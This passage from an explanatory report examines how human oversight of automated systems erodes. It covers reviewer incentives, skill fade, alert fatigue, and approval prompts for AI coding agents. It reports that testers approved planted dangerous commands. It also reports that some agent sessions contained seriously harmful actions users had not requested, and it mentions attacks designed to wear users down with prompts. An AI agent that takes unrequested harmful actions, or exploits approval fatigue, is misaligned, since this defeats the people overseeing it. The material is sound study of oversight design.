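As the search model predicts, people have less reason to put effort into checking a more accurate system. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua built his own model of the trade-off between AI quality and human effort and tested it on 181 professional recruiters. They judged job applicants' maths ability from 44 résumés, and he used data from an international test of adult skills so that he knew the right answers. Three groups had help from AI whose quality Harvard's HBS AI Institute puts at about 99, 85 and 75 percent, and a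 fourth group had no AI.

According to Big Think, recruiters with higher-quality AI spent less time and effort on each résumé, followed the AI's recommendations more blindly, and made worse judgements than recruiters with lower-quality AI. They also did not improve with practice, whereas the recruiters with the weaker AI got better at working with it.

Blind copying can't fully explain this result. If the percentages are the share of recommendations that were right, a recruiter who copied every recommendation would have scored 85 percent with the better of the two imperfect systems and 75 percent with the other. For the weaker system's users to score higher, they must have corrected many of its mistakes, or the other group must have overruled good advice. The experiment became widely known through Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence*, but it was still an unpublished working paper in December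 2024, according to Collins's *Human-AI collaboration* (2024). The experiment also compared systems of different quality, so it is only indirect evidence about what happens when people use one good system for a long time.

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, of the Wharton School, describe a "human-AI contracting paradox" in which vigilance becomes more expensive for employers to motivate as AI errors become rarer. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative summarises their work in *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*. An employer usually can't see how carefully someone is checking, so it ties pay to results. But when errors are rare, a careless reviewer gets almost the same results as a careful one.

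Paying for correct decisions can become expensive when errors are rare. As a simplified example, suppose the claims office pays the reviewer a bonus for every claim decided correctly. A 1.4-minute check catches half the errors, so if 2 percent of the automated decisions are wrong, checking raises the chance of a correct decision from 98 to 99 percent. If she wants at least $1 for the effort of each check, the bonus must be at least $100 per claim to make checking worthwhile. She would receive it on 98 of every 100 claims without checking any of them. If the error rate fell to 1 percent, the minimum bonus would double to $200.

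The office could instead pay her only for errors she catches. She would still need $100 for each one, but she would earn it on only one claim in 100, so the average cost would be $1 per claim. If errors became half as common, the payment would double and she would collect it half as often, so the average cost would stay the same. But her income would depend heavily on luck, and the office would have to confirm every error she reported to avoid paying her for needless objections. Both calculations leave out professional pride and concern for claimants, which may keep a reviewer checking when the money alone would not.

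### Approving less and interrupting more

Records of people using AI agents cover longer periods than any of these experiments. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, writes and runs code on a user's computer. The user can approve each action or let the agent work without asking. In Anthropic's 2026 figures, reported by The Decoder, new users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9 percent of work steps compared with about 5 percent for new users.

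Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving steps in advance to letting the agent work and stepping in when necessary. Its report, reproduced in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), describes trust building steadily. Anthropic adds that part of the change may come from people adjusting a default setting, because Claude Code at that time asked users to approve every action unless they told it not to.

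Fewer approvals do not necessarily mean less oversight. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97 percent of the agent's permission requests, so someone who stops approving each step may be giving up a check that had already become a habit. But the rise in interruptions doesn't prove that oversight stayed the same. People who approve each action can stop a bad one by refusing permission. Once they turn approvals off, they have to interrupt the agent to stop it, so some of the extra interruptions may simply replace refusals. People may also interrupt because they have changed their minds or want to add something.

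The comparison is also weak because people who reach 750 sessions liked the agent enough to keep using it, and may have trusted it more from the start. To find out whether experienced users oversee the agent better or worse, Anthropic would need to know how many harmful or mistaken actions the agent attempted in each group and how many the users stopped. The approval figures will also become harder to interpret. Anthropic has since made a mode with less manual review the default on several of its plans, so a new user who never approves anything may just have kept the default setting.

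The claims reviewer could not easily make the same change. A programmer can watch an agent work and stop it partway, but the reviewer receives each claim as a finished decision. If she stops reviewing every one, she must rely on alerts or samples.

### How long a correction lasts

In interviews for *Looks Fine to Me*, users described how their trust in AI built up. One person checked the AI's work at first, then decided to leave it to the AI after seeing that it did well. Another began checking again after the AI cited an article that didn't exist. In a follow-up experiment, 36 people each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two it had a defect that made the automated tests fail, and in the other two it had a defect that the tests did not detect.

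People fixed the hidden defect in 28 of the 71 tasks. In 65 of the 71, they did more checking than the experiment required, but much of it could not have exposed the problem. Some, for instance, reran the example they had been given or asked the agent to check its own code. In one task, the agent's code ignored refunds when it added up a customer's bill. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would have revealed the error, but testing a cancelled charge would not. People were highly confident in 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed the defect.

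A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came in the next task, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and some defects were far harder to find than others, so *Looks Fine to Me* treats the result as suggestive. If the effect fades that fast, it would hardly help in the claims office, where almost every error comes after a long run of correct decisions.

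This seems to conflict with the students in the life-support simulation, who checked more thoroughly for two hours after one failure. Another result from the programming experiment may help reconcile the two. After the first three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had performed, and in the next three they fixed 18 of 35 hidden defects, up from 10 of 36. They did extra checks in about the same share of tasks as before, but more of those checks could reveal the defect. A failed test had shown them that the tests were working, but after the first round many of them saw that the tests had passed faulty code, which gave them a reason to keep looking even when everything seemed fine. Practice may also explain some of the improvement.

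Evidence over several months is weaker. In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026) surveyed students and staff at a German university three times in about six months, with 21, 36 and 23 participants respectively. The share who used AI every day rose from 52 to 96 percent. People remained confident that the answers they got with ChatGPT were correct, but on harder problems they became less confident that they could prove it.

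This could mean that people were relying on answers they could no longer verify. However, Hümmer and colleagues asked people about their confidence and did not watch them check anything. People joined and left between surveys, and the study had no comparison group or statistical tests. Participants' accuracy was 95 percent on the easiest of four maths problems and 48 percent on the hardest, but that is a difference between problems, not a decline over time. The study shows how quickly a small academic group took up AI, but provides little evidence of how long use affected their checking.

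### Losing the ability to check

A reviewer who has grown careless can start reading files properly again if she has a reason to, but reading more slowly won't be enough if she has forgotten how to recognise a wrong decision. The programming experiment gives a rough indication of how much ability matters. Better programmers fixed more of the hidden defects, but people with more experience of AI agents did not. Beginners fixed 17 percent, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced programmers 57 percent, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers.

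A colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025), described in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026), comes closest to showing a loss of ability. It covered several centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer, and looked only at procedures performed without AI. Doctors found adenomas in 28.4 percent of these procedures before the centres introduced AI and in 22.4 percent afterwards, a fall of about a fifth.

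The study was observational, so it can't show that using AI caused the fall. Gan and Gan point out that a change in effort or in the mix of patients could also have caused it. For example, if doctors tended to use AI for patients at higher risk, the patients they examined without it would have had fewer adenomas to find. The doctors may also have been busier in the later period. The detection rate is also not a hit rate, because nobody knows how many adenomas the doctors missed.

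Even if AI was the cause, the doctors might have lost the habit of searching hard rather than the ability to find adenomas. Researchers could check by testing doctors on the same recorded examinations before and after months of working with AI, giving them plenty of time and telling them clearly that it is a test. Doctors would probably do worse the second time if they had lost skill, but not if they had only become less careful. The claims office could run a similar test with old files whose correct decisions it already knows.

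Researchers have studied the same problem for longer in aviation. Gan and Gan cite simulator research by Casner and colleagues (2014), who found that airline pilots used to automation kept their skill at handling the controls better than the thinking skills that manual flying requires. In a study of 126 airline pilots, recent practice predicted how well they flew a precise manual approach better than total flying experience did. This evidence is correlational too, but it is a reason not to assume that a reviewer with 20 years in the job will keep her skill without using it. Her work is also mostly judgement, which seems to fade sooner than skill at the controls.

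### When an automated checker stops working

Gan and Gan's own contribution is a model of how much checking skill an organisation should keep when it also has an automated checker. In the claims office, this would be a second program that examines the first one's decisions and helps the reviewer find errors. The model measures detection by d′. If the evidence from different sources is independent, the squares of their d′ values add up:

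d′² = what an untrained person can tell + the reviewer's skill + what the automated checker adds

In Gan and Gan's main example, an untrained person contributes 0.25, the strongest checker adds 16, and the skill kept by an organisation that has had the checker for a long time adds only 0.48. The total is 16.73, and d′, its square root, is about 4.1. At a false alarm rate of 5 percent, the organisation catches 99.3 percent of errors. When the checker fails, the total falls to 0.73 and d′ to about 0.85, and people catch 21.5 percent of errors at the same false alarm rate.

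| Automated checker | Skill kept | Errors caught while it works | Errors caught when it first fails | After 10 periods without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Strongest | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

The organisation in this example counts the full harm from every missed error and knows that skills fade, so it is not complacent. But when the checker already finds nearly every error, a more skilled reviewer catches very few more, and practice is no longer worth the effort. Detection recovers after a failure because the organisation starts rebuilding its skills at once, but the early errors have already got through.

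These results come from parameters that Gan and Gan chose, not from measurements of real offices. The main conclusion also assumes that people and tools can partly replace each other. Some tools instead make expert judgement more valuable, and an organisation with such a tool might have good reason to keep more skill. A strong checker can also still be worth buying. In the table, the organisation with the strongest checker misses 8.8 percent of errors, averaged over periods when the checker works and periods when it doesn't, compared with 15.0 percent for the organisation with the weakest.

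That average assumes that errors are equally common whether or not the checker is working, but one change could both increase errors and stop the checker from working. If an insurer introduces a new type of policy, for example, the claims system may make more mistakes on those files and the checker may be unable to assess them. The office would then most need its reviewer's skill after that skill had declined.

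Retraining her when that happens would not protect the claims that arrive before the training takes effect. Suppose her skill fades by 10 percent a month and new training takes four months to help. To have enough skill in the fourth month, after three months of fading, she must start with 1.37 times the amount the work requires (1 ÷ 0.9³). As a stopgap, the office could ask her to object more readily. In the example with the strongest checker, accepting a false alarm rate of 20 percent instead of 5 percent raises detection at the start of the failure from 21.5 to 50.6 percent. But in 1,000 claims with 980 right decisions, it also raises needless objections from 49 to 196.

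### Training that includes failures

Everyone in Manzey and colleagues' experiments had been told before the session that the aid was not perfect and that they should check its diagnoses. In the second experiment, about one in five of those who had never seen it fail (nine people) still followed the wrong diagnosis, compared with one in 20 of those who had (two people). The size of the difference is uncertain with so few people, but Bahner, Hüper and Manzey also found that people who had not experienced failures in training were less likely to verify the aid's diagnoses properly.

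An office could therefore include wrong decisions in a reviewer's training and let her discover some of them after she has accepted them. The examples would have to cover the kinds of error the system makes, since people's experience of missed alarms did not carry over to wrong diagnoses. Practice with miscalculated payments might do little to prepare the claims reviewer for a misread medical report. Even after training, errors would still be rare in her daily work, and the low-prevalence effect would make them easy to miss.

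None of these experiments shows how long the benefit of failure training lasts. The longest observation after an early failure was two hours. An office that trains its reviewers once and tests them again after three and six months would learn more about this than it could from the published experiments.

### Returning the task to manual control

Another remedy is to take the automation away for a while. Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* relays a suggestion that organisations do this periodically to maintain people's skills. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) had tested a version of this as a way to improve monitoring, using a flight simulation like the one in the 1993 experiments. A computer monitored the gauges over three 30-minute sessions. In the middle of the second session, one group took over the gauges for 10 minutes.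 People in a second group did so only if they had been monitoring poorly, and the gauges stayed automated throughout for a third group.

All the groups missed many of the computer's failures in the first 40 minutes. The two groups that then did the task manually for 10 minutes detected significantly more failures afterwards than before. This is encouraging because the interruption was small and the benefit continued after the computer took over again. But the experiment followed people for less than an hour afterwards, and they probably regained attention to the gauges, whereas 10 minutes of manual work would not restore a skill that had faded over a year.

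Hancock (2013), in *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance*, warns of problems each time a person takes control or gives it up. He instead tested a permanent division of the work with 12 pilots in a flight simulator. The computer found and identified targets on the ground, and either the pilot or the computer fired the weapon. The pilots responded faster to changes in the aircraft's instruments when they kept the firing decision than when the computer did everything. The automated trials lasted only six minutes, so they show an immediate benefit of staying involved but not whether it would last over long use. In the claims office, a similar division would have the system gather the facts and calculate the amounts, while the reviewer decided whether to pay.

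The law requires regular practice in some industries. Gan and Gan describe the US rules for nuclear reactor operators, who keep an active licence only if they work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts in the role every quarter. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning. US airline pilots must have made three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft in the previous 90 days. In 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration also encouraged airlines to give pilots more manual flying, but three years later government inspectors found that the agency lacked a good way to determine how often pilots did it.

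Under a practice rule, the claims reviewer might decide 10 of her 120 claims from the original documents before seeing the system's decision. If each took 10 minutes, she would have 380 minutes left for the other 110, or about 3.5 minutes per claim instead of 4. Her chance of finding an error in one of those 110 claims would fall from 86 to 82 percent under the exponential search law. But she would practise the whole judgement every day, and the office could compare her unaided decisions with the system's and investigate where they differed.

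## Why do people stop responding to alerts?

An alert can save the claims reviewer from searching every file. A detector, such as a second program that compares each decision with the documents, flags decisions that look wrong, and she opens those first. This works only while she takes the flags seriously, and many people who receive alerts all day stop doing so. A common reason is that most of the alerts are false, which can happen even when the detector is good.

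### Why a good detector can give mostly false alerts

Suppose the detector flags 90 percent of wrong decisions and 5 percent of right ones. Alert precision, the share of alerts that point to a real error, also depends on the base rate:

alert precision = bH ÷ (bH + (1 − b)F)

Here b is the base rate of wrong decisions, H is the share of wrong decisions that the detector flags, and F is the share of right decisions that it flags. When 2 percent of decisions are wrong, bH is 0.02 × 0.90, or 0.018, and (1 − b)F is 0.98 × 0.05, or 0.049. Precision is 0.018 ÷ 0.067, or 27 percent. When 0.2 percent are wrong, bH is 0.002 × 0.90, or 0.0018, and (1 − b)F is 0.998 × 0.05, or 0.0499. Precision is 0.0018 ÷ 0.0517, or 3.5 percent.

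| Per 10,000 decisions | 2% are wrong | 0.2% are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real alerts | 180 | 18 |
| False alerts | 490 | 499 |
| Alert precision | 27% | 3.5% |
| Errors without an alert | 20 | 2 |

The detector is equally good in both columns. False alerts come from right decisions, and a tenfold improvement in the claims system barely changes the number of those, so the reviewer gets about as many false alerts as before and far fewer real ones. To reach 50 percent precision at the lower base rate, the detector would have to flag only 0.18 percent of right decisions while still catching 90 percent of wrong ones. Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995), in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*, noted that even very sensitive detectors with very strict thresholds often have low precision.

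Imprecise alerts can still be worth answering. At 3.5 percent precision, a flagged claim is about 17 times as likely to be wrong as the average claim. With the search model's threshold of 1 percent, each of these alerts is worth about 2.5 minutes of checking. A reviewer who ignores them is making a mistake unless a long queue makes her time several times more valuable.

### How people respond to false alarms

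In *Cry Wolf* (1984), the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz used the term "false alarm effect" for the credibility a warning system loses after a false alarm. People rarely lose all confidence at once. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (1995), Bliss, Gilson and Deaton found that about 90 percent of participants responded to alarms roughly as often as they expected them to be true. The other 10 percent or so responded to all of the alarms or none of them.

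Matching is a poor strategy when the alerts all look alike. In 1,000 claims with 20 errors, the detector raises 67 alerts, 18 of them real. If the reviewer answers 27 percent of the alerts at random, she opens 18 files and finds about 5 of the 18 flagged errors. Since she can't tell the alerts apart, either all 67 are worth her time or none are. Answering only some makes sense if she can tell at a glance which are more likely to be real.

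Joachim Meyer (2004) distinguished two kinds of trust in an alert system: compliance, which means acting when the system raises an alert, and reliance, which means taking no action when it is silent. (Reliance usually has a broader meaning, which is accepting any automated output without an independent check.) In principle, the two should be separate, because whether to act on an alert depends on how many alerts are false, and whether to trust silence depends on how many errors the detector misses.

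In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) tested whether the two are independent. They had 32 students use a joystick to keep a drifting target centred while watching a deliberately hard-to-read gauge. The students had to press a key if the gauge left its safe range, which happened in half of the 80 half-minute trials. One group had no aid, and another had an aid that was always right. The other two groups had aids that were right in 60 percent of trials. One aid caught all 40 failures but raised 32 false alarms, and the other raised no false alarms but missed 32 failures. The students knew which kind of mistake to expect.

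| Aid | Alerts in 80 trials | Sensitivity (d′) | Seconds to respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3.03 | 0.82 |
| Always right | 40 | 3.20 | 0.42 |
| Prone to false alarms | 72 | 2.04 | 1.91 |
| Prone to misses | 8 | 2.61 | 0.88 |

Students whose aid gave false alarms detected failures less accurately and more slowly than those whose aid missed failures, and they also did worse than students with no aid. They still agreed with 93 percent of the true alerts. Their slow responses suggest that they checked the gauge before agreeing, as an office would want a reviewer to do, yet they accepted 35 percent of the false alarms.

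False alarms also weakened their trust in the aid's silence, although this aid never missed a failure. They could have ignored the gauge until they heard an alert, but their steering suffered even before any alert sounded, with an average error of 243, compared with between about 100 and 130 for students with a perfect aid or none. Students whose aid missed failures, and who therefore had good reason to keep looking at the gauge, averaged 182, which was not significantly different from 243.

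Dixon and colleagues conclude that false alarms do more harm than misses, but that may not hold for the claims office. After every trial, the screen told the students whether they had been right, so they learned about the misses and made up for them. They accepted the aid's silence in only 5 percent of the trials where it had missed a failure. The claims reviewer usually gets no such feedback, so she might trust a detector that misses most errors and never find out. The aid that gave false alarms also raised an alert in nine trials out of ten, so it made sense for the students to look at the gauge in advance.

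In Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler's *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* (2012), sixty students looked for the digit 3 in blurred grids of numbers, half of which contained one. Before most grids, they saw a red cue for "threat" or a green one for "no threat", and both were sometimes wrong. When the green cue became less accurate, the students were no less willing to act on the red one. But when the red cue was right 75 percent of the time instead of 95 percent, they stopped giving the green cue any weight, even though it was still right 90 percent of the time.

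This suggests that false alarms can reduce people's trust in both a system's alerts and its silence. But the evidence is mixed. At least one other experiment found that misses also made people slightly less willing to act on alerts. Wiczorek and colleagues cite work by Gérard and Manzey (2010) in which a few misses were enough to reduce trust in silence, while precision had to fall a long way before people stopped acting on alerts.

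### Precision, volume and repetition

The students who got 32 false alarms also got nine times as many alerts as those with the miss-prone aid. They may have done worse because they distrusted the alerts or because the alerts kept interrupting them. In practice, distrust and interruption usually occur together, often with a third problem, repeats of the same alert.

An office needs to know why its reviewers have stopped responding to alerts, because each cause has a different remedy. If most alerts are false, the office needs a better detector or a different threshold. If there are too many alerts, even correct ones will go unanswered, and the office needs more reviewers or fewer alerts. If a reviewer sees the same warning about the same claimant each time she opens the file, the system could hide it once she has dealt with it, until the file changes.

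In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tried to separate such causes using the records of 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at health centres in and around New York. Over three and a half years, these clinicians received about 1.27 million reminders, for example to offer a vaccine, and 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. The typical clinician accepted 19 percent of the reminders and almost none of the warnings.

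Ancker and colleagues found that for each additional reminder per appointment, clinicians' likelihood of accepting any one reminder was 30 percent lower. It was also 10 percent lower for every 5-percentage-point increase in the share of a clinician's reminders that were repeats, meaning the clinician had already seen the same reminder for the same patient that year. About a quarter of all reminders were repeats. Clinicians who saw more patients, or had more appointments in a year, were no less likely to accept a reminder.

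People may accept a smaller share of alerts as volume rises partly because their time is limited. A clinician who gets three reminders per appointment and accepts 20 percent of them acts on 0.6 per appointment. If she gets four and her acceptance rate is 30 percent lower, at 14 percent, she acts on 0.56. She does almost the same amount of extra work in both cases, as we would expect if an appointment has time for only a limited number of extra tasks. Similarly, the software reviewers wrote about three detailed reviews a month, however many pull requests arrived.

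The effect of repetition is harder to interpret. Clinicians rejected 88 percent of a reminder's repeats if they had rejected it the first time, and 52 percent if they had accepted it. For drug warnings, the figures were 99.9 and 58 percent. But a clinician who had a good reason to reject a warning in March probably still has that reason in June, so rejecting it again doesn't show that she has stopped paying attention. Ancker and colleagues also used repeats as a stand-in for uninformative alerts, because nobody could judge more than a million alerts by hand, so their result can't fully separate the effect of repetition from that of low precision.

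They also looked for people getting used to an alert over time, and found little sign of it. Acceptance peaked early and then fell for only one of six new reminders. That reminder was for flu vaccination, and patients who came in late in the season had often had the vaccine elsewhere. But six reminders are too few to settle the matter, and in an earlier trial that they cite, doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for research fell from about 50 to 35 percent over 36 weeks.

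The finding about workload also has limits. A count of appointments per year doesn't show how rushed each one was, and Ancker and colleagues had no data on time pressure or interruptions. They also didn't judge which rejections were mistakes. Clinicians who received more drug warnings per appointment accepted reminders more often, which doesn't fit the idea that every extra alert makes people less responsive. Those clinicians may have had patients with more complicated needs.

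### Hospitals and security centres today

More recent hospital studies report the same complaints. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* (2026) reviews 48 studies of alerts from devices that patients wear on the ward. Thirty reported negative effects, 14 positive and 4 mixed. Staff ignored some alarms, including ones that could signal a patient getting worse, and in some hospitals they deliberately switched alarms off. These counts don't show how large the effects were or how many patients were harmed, but they suggest that hospitals have not solved the problem.

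Bad timing can make people dismiss even a correct alert. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026), one clinician described opening a patient's chart with a specific goal and getting a request to update something else. The reminders in the New York study also usually appeared when clinicians opened a chart, which may be one reason for their low acceptance. Another participant in the 2026 study reported no fatigue from a poor alert system, because nobody relied on its alerts. Surveys of how tired staff feel could therefore miss wards where people have stopped relying on alerts.

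Security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's computer networks for attacks, have some of the lowest alert precision anywhere. Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, cite measurements from one large site where about one in 10,000 daily alerts was linked to a real attack. Analysts cope by suppressing whole classes of alert, skimming by severity and relying on the scores their tools assign. These habits leave gaps that a skilled attacker can use.

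*Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) cites a 2023 survey by Vectra AI, a security company. Teams in the survey received an average of 4,484 alerts a day, could not act on 67 percent of them, and considered 83 percent false. Vectra sells products that detect attacks, so it benefits if the problem looks serious. Its figure implies a precision of about 17 percent, more than a thousand times the share at the other site. The two figures may use different definitions of a false alert, since an alert can correctly report an unusual login that turns out to be harmless.

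These teams would have too many alerts to check even if every alert were real. At 2 minutes each, 4,484 alerts would take about 150 hours, or the full shifts of 19 people. Precision affects how much time the team wastes on false alerts, but not how much time it has.

Conklin and colleagues also describe alerts that are accurate but useless. A sailor watching a submarine's network display may see warnings about faults that only a shipyard can repair, or that came with the system and will never clear. If these warnings counted as correct, the detector would have excellent precision, but the sailor would learn to ignore the display. The paper proposes a design and does not test it, but the example shows why an office should count an alert as useful only if its recipient can act on it.

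### Approval prompts for AI agents

A coding agent that asks permission before it acts is also sending alerts. When Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced an automated alternative in March 2026, Claude Code asked by default before every file change and every shell command (a typed instruction to the computer). Prompting this way is like using a detector that flags everything. It catches every dangerous action but also flags every harmless one, so its precision is no higher than the base rate of dangerous actions. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, 999 prompts in 1,000 are false alarms. The prompts are also numerous and look much alike.

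In 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology asked companies how to secure AI agents. Anthropic and Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, both called approval fatigue a core vulnerability, because users get used to confirming actions and begin to approve them without scrutiny. Microsoft argued that only uncertain or higher-impact actions should go to a person. Researchers at Google DeepMind have also anticipated attacks that deliberately wear users down with prompts. All of these companies build agents and benefit if users accept fewer interruptions, so their agreement is weaker evidence than independent research would be.

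The figure people quote most often is the share of prompts that users approve. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports 93 percent, and the company's later figure, from August 2026, is 97 percent. Anthropic doesn't explain how it calculated the first figure, so the difference may not be a real increase.

Many users also skip some or all of the prompts, much as some hospital staff switch off alarms. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed. Such rules make the approval rate harder to interpret, because it no longer counts commands that the user would have approved anyway.

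### What a high approval rate can show

A careful user and a careless one can have the same approval rate. Suppose three users each see 10,000 prompts and refuse 300.

| User | Dangerous actions | Dangerous actions refused | Safe actions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect judge | 300 | 300 | 0 |
| Refuses at random | 300 | 9 | 291 |
| Alert but overcautious | 10 | 9 | 291 |

All three approve 97 percent of prompts. The first makes no mistakes, the second lets through 291 dangerous actions, and the third lets through one. The approval rate alone isn't enough to tell them apart, and the figure for the Spanish police had the same problem.

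Anthropic adds that users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code proposes before starting a task, and takes this as a sign that they examine plans more closely. They may, but a plan also contains much more to disagree with than a single command does, and a user can reject one because she prefers a different approach. The comparison shows that users don't approve everything, but it can't show how carefully they read the commands.

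A better test is to plant a dangerous command and see who approves it. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research company and had them work on coding tasks in a test environment. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation but not what it measured. Partway through, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

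This is much stronger evidence of careless approval than the 97 percent, because a careful reader should have refused nearly all of these commands. It probably overstates the problem in real work, since the testers weren't risking their own projects. Anthropic also ran the study in support of its own product, an automated check that blocked 937 of the same commands. Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers refused safe commands, so nobody can calculate their sensitivity. The low hit rate could mean that they didn't read the prompts, or that they read them but needed overwhelming evidence to object.

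The drop from 17 to 5 percent has several possible explanations too. The testers' attention may have faded, or they may have learned from 50 harmless prompts to expect another one. Testers who got through 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those with the automated check. But users chose their own mode, and Anthropic recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to live systems, so the manually approved sessions may have been riskier to begin with.

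To find out why people approve dangerous commands, a researcher could vary one cause at a time. For one group, removing half the prompts at random would halve the volume without changing precision, the share of prompts that flag dangerous commands. For a second group, removing the same number of prompts, but only for harmless commands, would also raise precision. If only the second group caught more of the planted dangerous commands, false alarms would be the cause. To test the effect of repetition, a third group could see as many prompts as the first, with the same precision but far fewer repeated commands. Each group would also need some unusual but safe commands, so that the researcher could distinguish users who read the prompts from users who simply refused more of them.

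## When should a system ask a person to look?

If a system asks a person about everything, she approves most of it carelessly, and if it never asks, nobody checks at all. For a single decision, an alert is worthwhile when a look is expected to save more than it costs:

probability of error × chance that the look catches it × cost of a missed error > cost of the look

Suppose the claims reviewer spends 2 minutes on each alert. Under the exponential search law, she has a 63 percent chance of finding an error that is present. If each missed error loses 200 minutes, checking is worthwhile when the probability of an error is above 2 ÷ (0.63 × 200), or about 1.6 percent. If she spends 4 minutes, she finds 86 percent of errors, but the probability must be above 2.3 percent because she is less likely to find an error in the later minutes than in the early ones.

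A short look can therefore be worth requesting even when the risk is too low to justify a full check. In Lijo's experiment with an AI reviewer, a full check was worthwhile only above an error rate of 4.5 percent. But a single lookup caught about a third of the seeded errors, so doing only that lookup would have been worthwhile above about 1.5 percent.

The rule leaves out the time lost to needless objections. If the claims reviewer wrongly objects to 5 percent of correct decisions, and each of these objections wastes 20 minutes, an alert takes about one minute more on average and the threshold rises from 1.6 to about 2.4 percent. An alert is also pointless if the file lacks the document she needs to find the error.

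Many systems estimate the chance that a claim is valid, rather than the chance that their own decision is wrong. A system that pays a claim with a 90 percent chance of being valid has a 10 percent chance of being wrong, and its decisions are most likely to be wrong when the chance of validity is near 50 percent. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) concludes that, with a fixed review budget and accurate probabilities, people should review the cases closest to 50 percent. This maximises the number of correct decisions, treating every mistake as equally harmful. If refusing a valid claim does three times as much harm as paying an invalid one, the system should pay whenever the chance of validity is above 25 percent, and the most valuable cases to review are those near 25 percent.

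### When the stated risk is wrong

A system's risk estimates are calibrated if they match how often its decisions are wrong. For example, about 5 percent of the decisions it gives a 5 percent risk should turn out to be wrong. Suppose it gives a group of claims a 1 percent risk when the true risk is 4 percent. With an alert threshold of 1.6 percent, the reviewer gets no alerts for these claims, and the office loses about 3.1 minutes on each because she doesn't check it. If the system instead gives a 4 percent risk when the true risk is 1 percent, the office loses about 0.7 minutes on each unnecessary alert. The underestimate is also harder to discover, because nobody opens those files.

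If the system understates every risk by the same factor, it still ranks the claims correctly. The office can then lower the alert threshold or have people check the 120 claims the system ranks riskiest. Neither change helps if the system is most confident about the claims it has misread. The office has to audit a random sample at each level of stated risk, including claims that raised no alert, to find out whether this is happening.

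Even a well-calibrated system may not be able to tell riskier cases from safer ones. In the claims office, a system that gave every claim a 2 percent risk would be perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing which claims to check. In *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024) measured both calibration and the ability to tell cases apart in a model that detects bank fraud. After they weighted cases by the cost of mistakes, the model's stated probabilities were off by an average of 1.1 to 4.8 percentage points, depending on the scenario. But given one fraudulent and one legitimate application, it gave the fraudulent one the higher risk only 70 to 76 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

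### Too few alerts and too many

The rule applies to one alert at a time, but all the alerts in a shift must be handled in the same 480 minutes. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) says that the number of outputs multiplied by the time each one needs can't exceed the reviewers' available time. It cites evidence from patent offices, where examiners get fewer hours per application after a promotion. They then search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less likely to be valid. Only the time of people who can judge the case counts toward the limit. Bartolucci and Vivo point out that these people may be a small group of specialists, so an office with 20 clerks can have only one person able to answer its hardest alerts.

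Suppose 480 claims arrive in a shift and 2 percent of the decisions, or 9.6, are wrong. A detector ranks the decisions by risk. The 30 riskiest contain 40 percent of the errors, or 3.84, and the 120 riskiest contain 80 percent, or 7.68. The reviewer divides her shift equally among the claims the system asks her to check, and her mean search time is 2 minutes.

| Claims flagged | Minutes for each | Errors among them | Chance of finding each | Errors caught | Errors missed |
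|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 16 | 3.84 | 99.97% | 3.8 | 5.8 |
| 120 | 4 | 7.68 | 86% | 6.6 | 3.0 |
| 480 | 1 | 9.6 | 39% | 3.8 | 5.8 |

With 30 alerts, the reviewer finds practically every error in the files she opens, but most of the errors are in files she never sees. With 480, she opens every file that contains an error but has too little time to find most of the errors. She misses more than half of them in both cases, even though the calculation assumes that she never gets tired, bored or distrustful.

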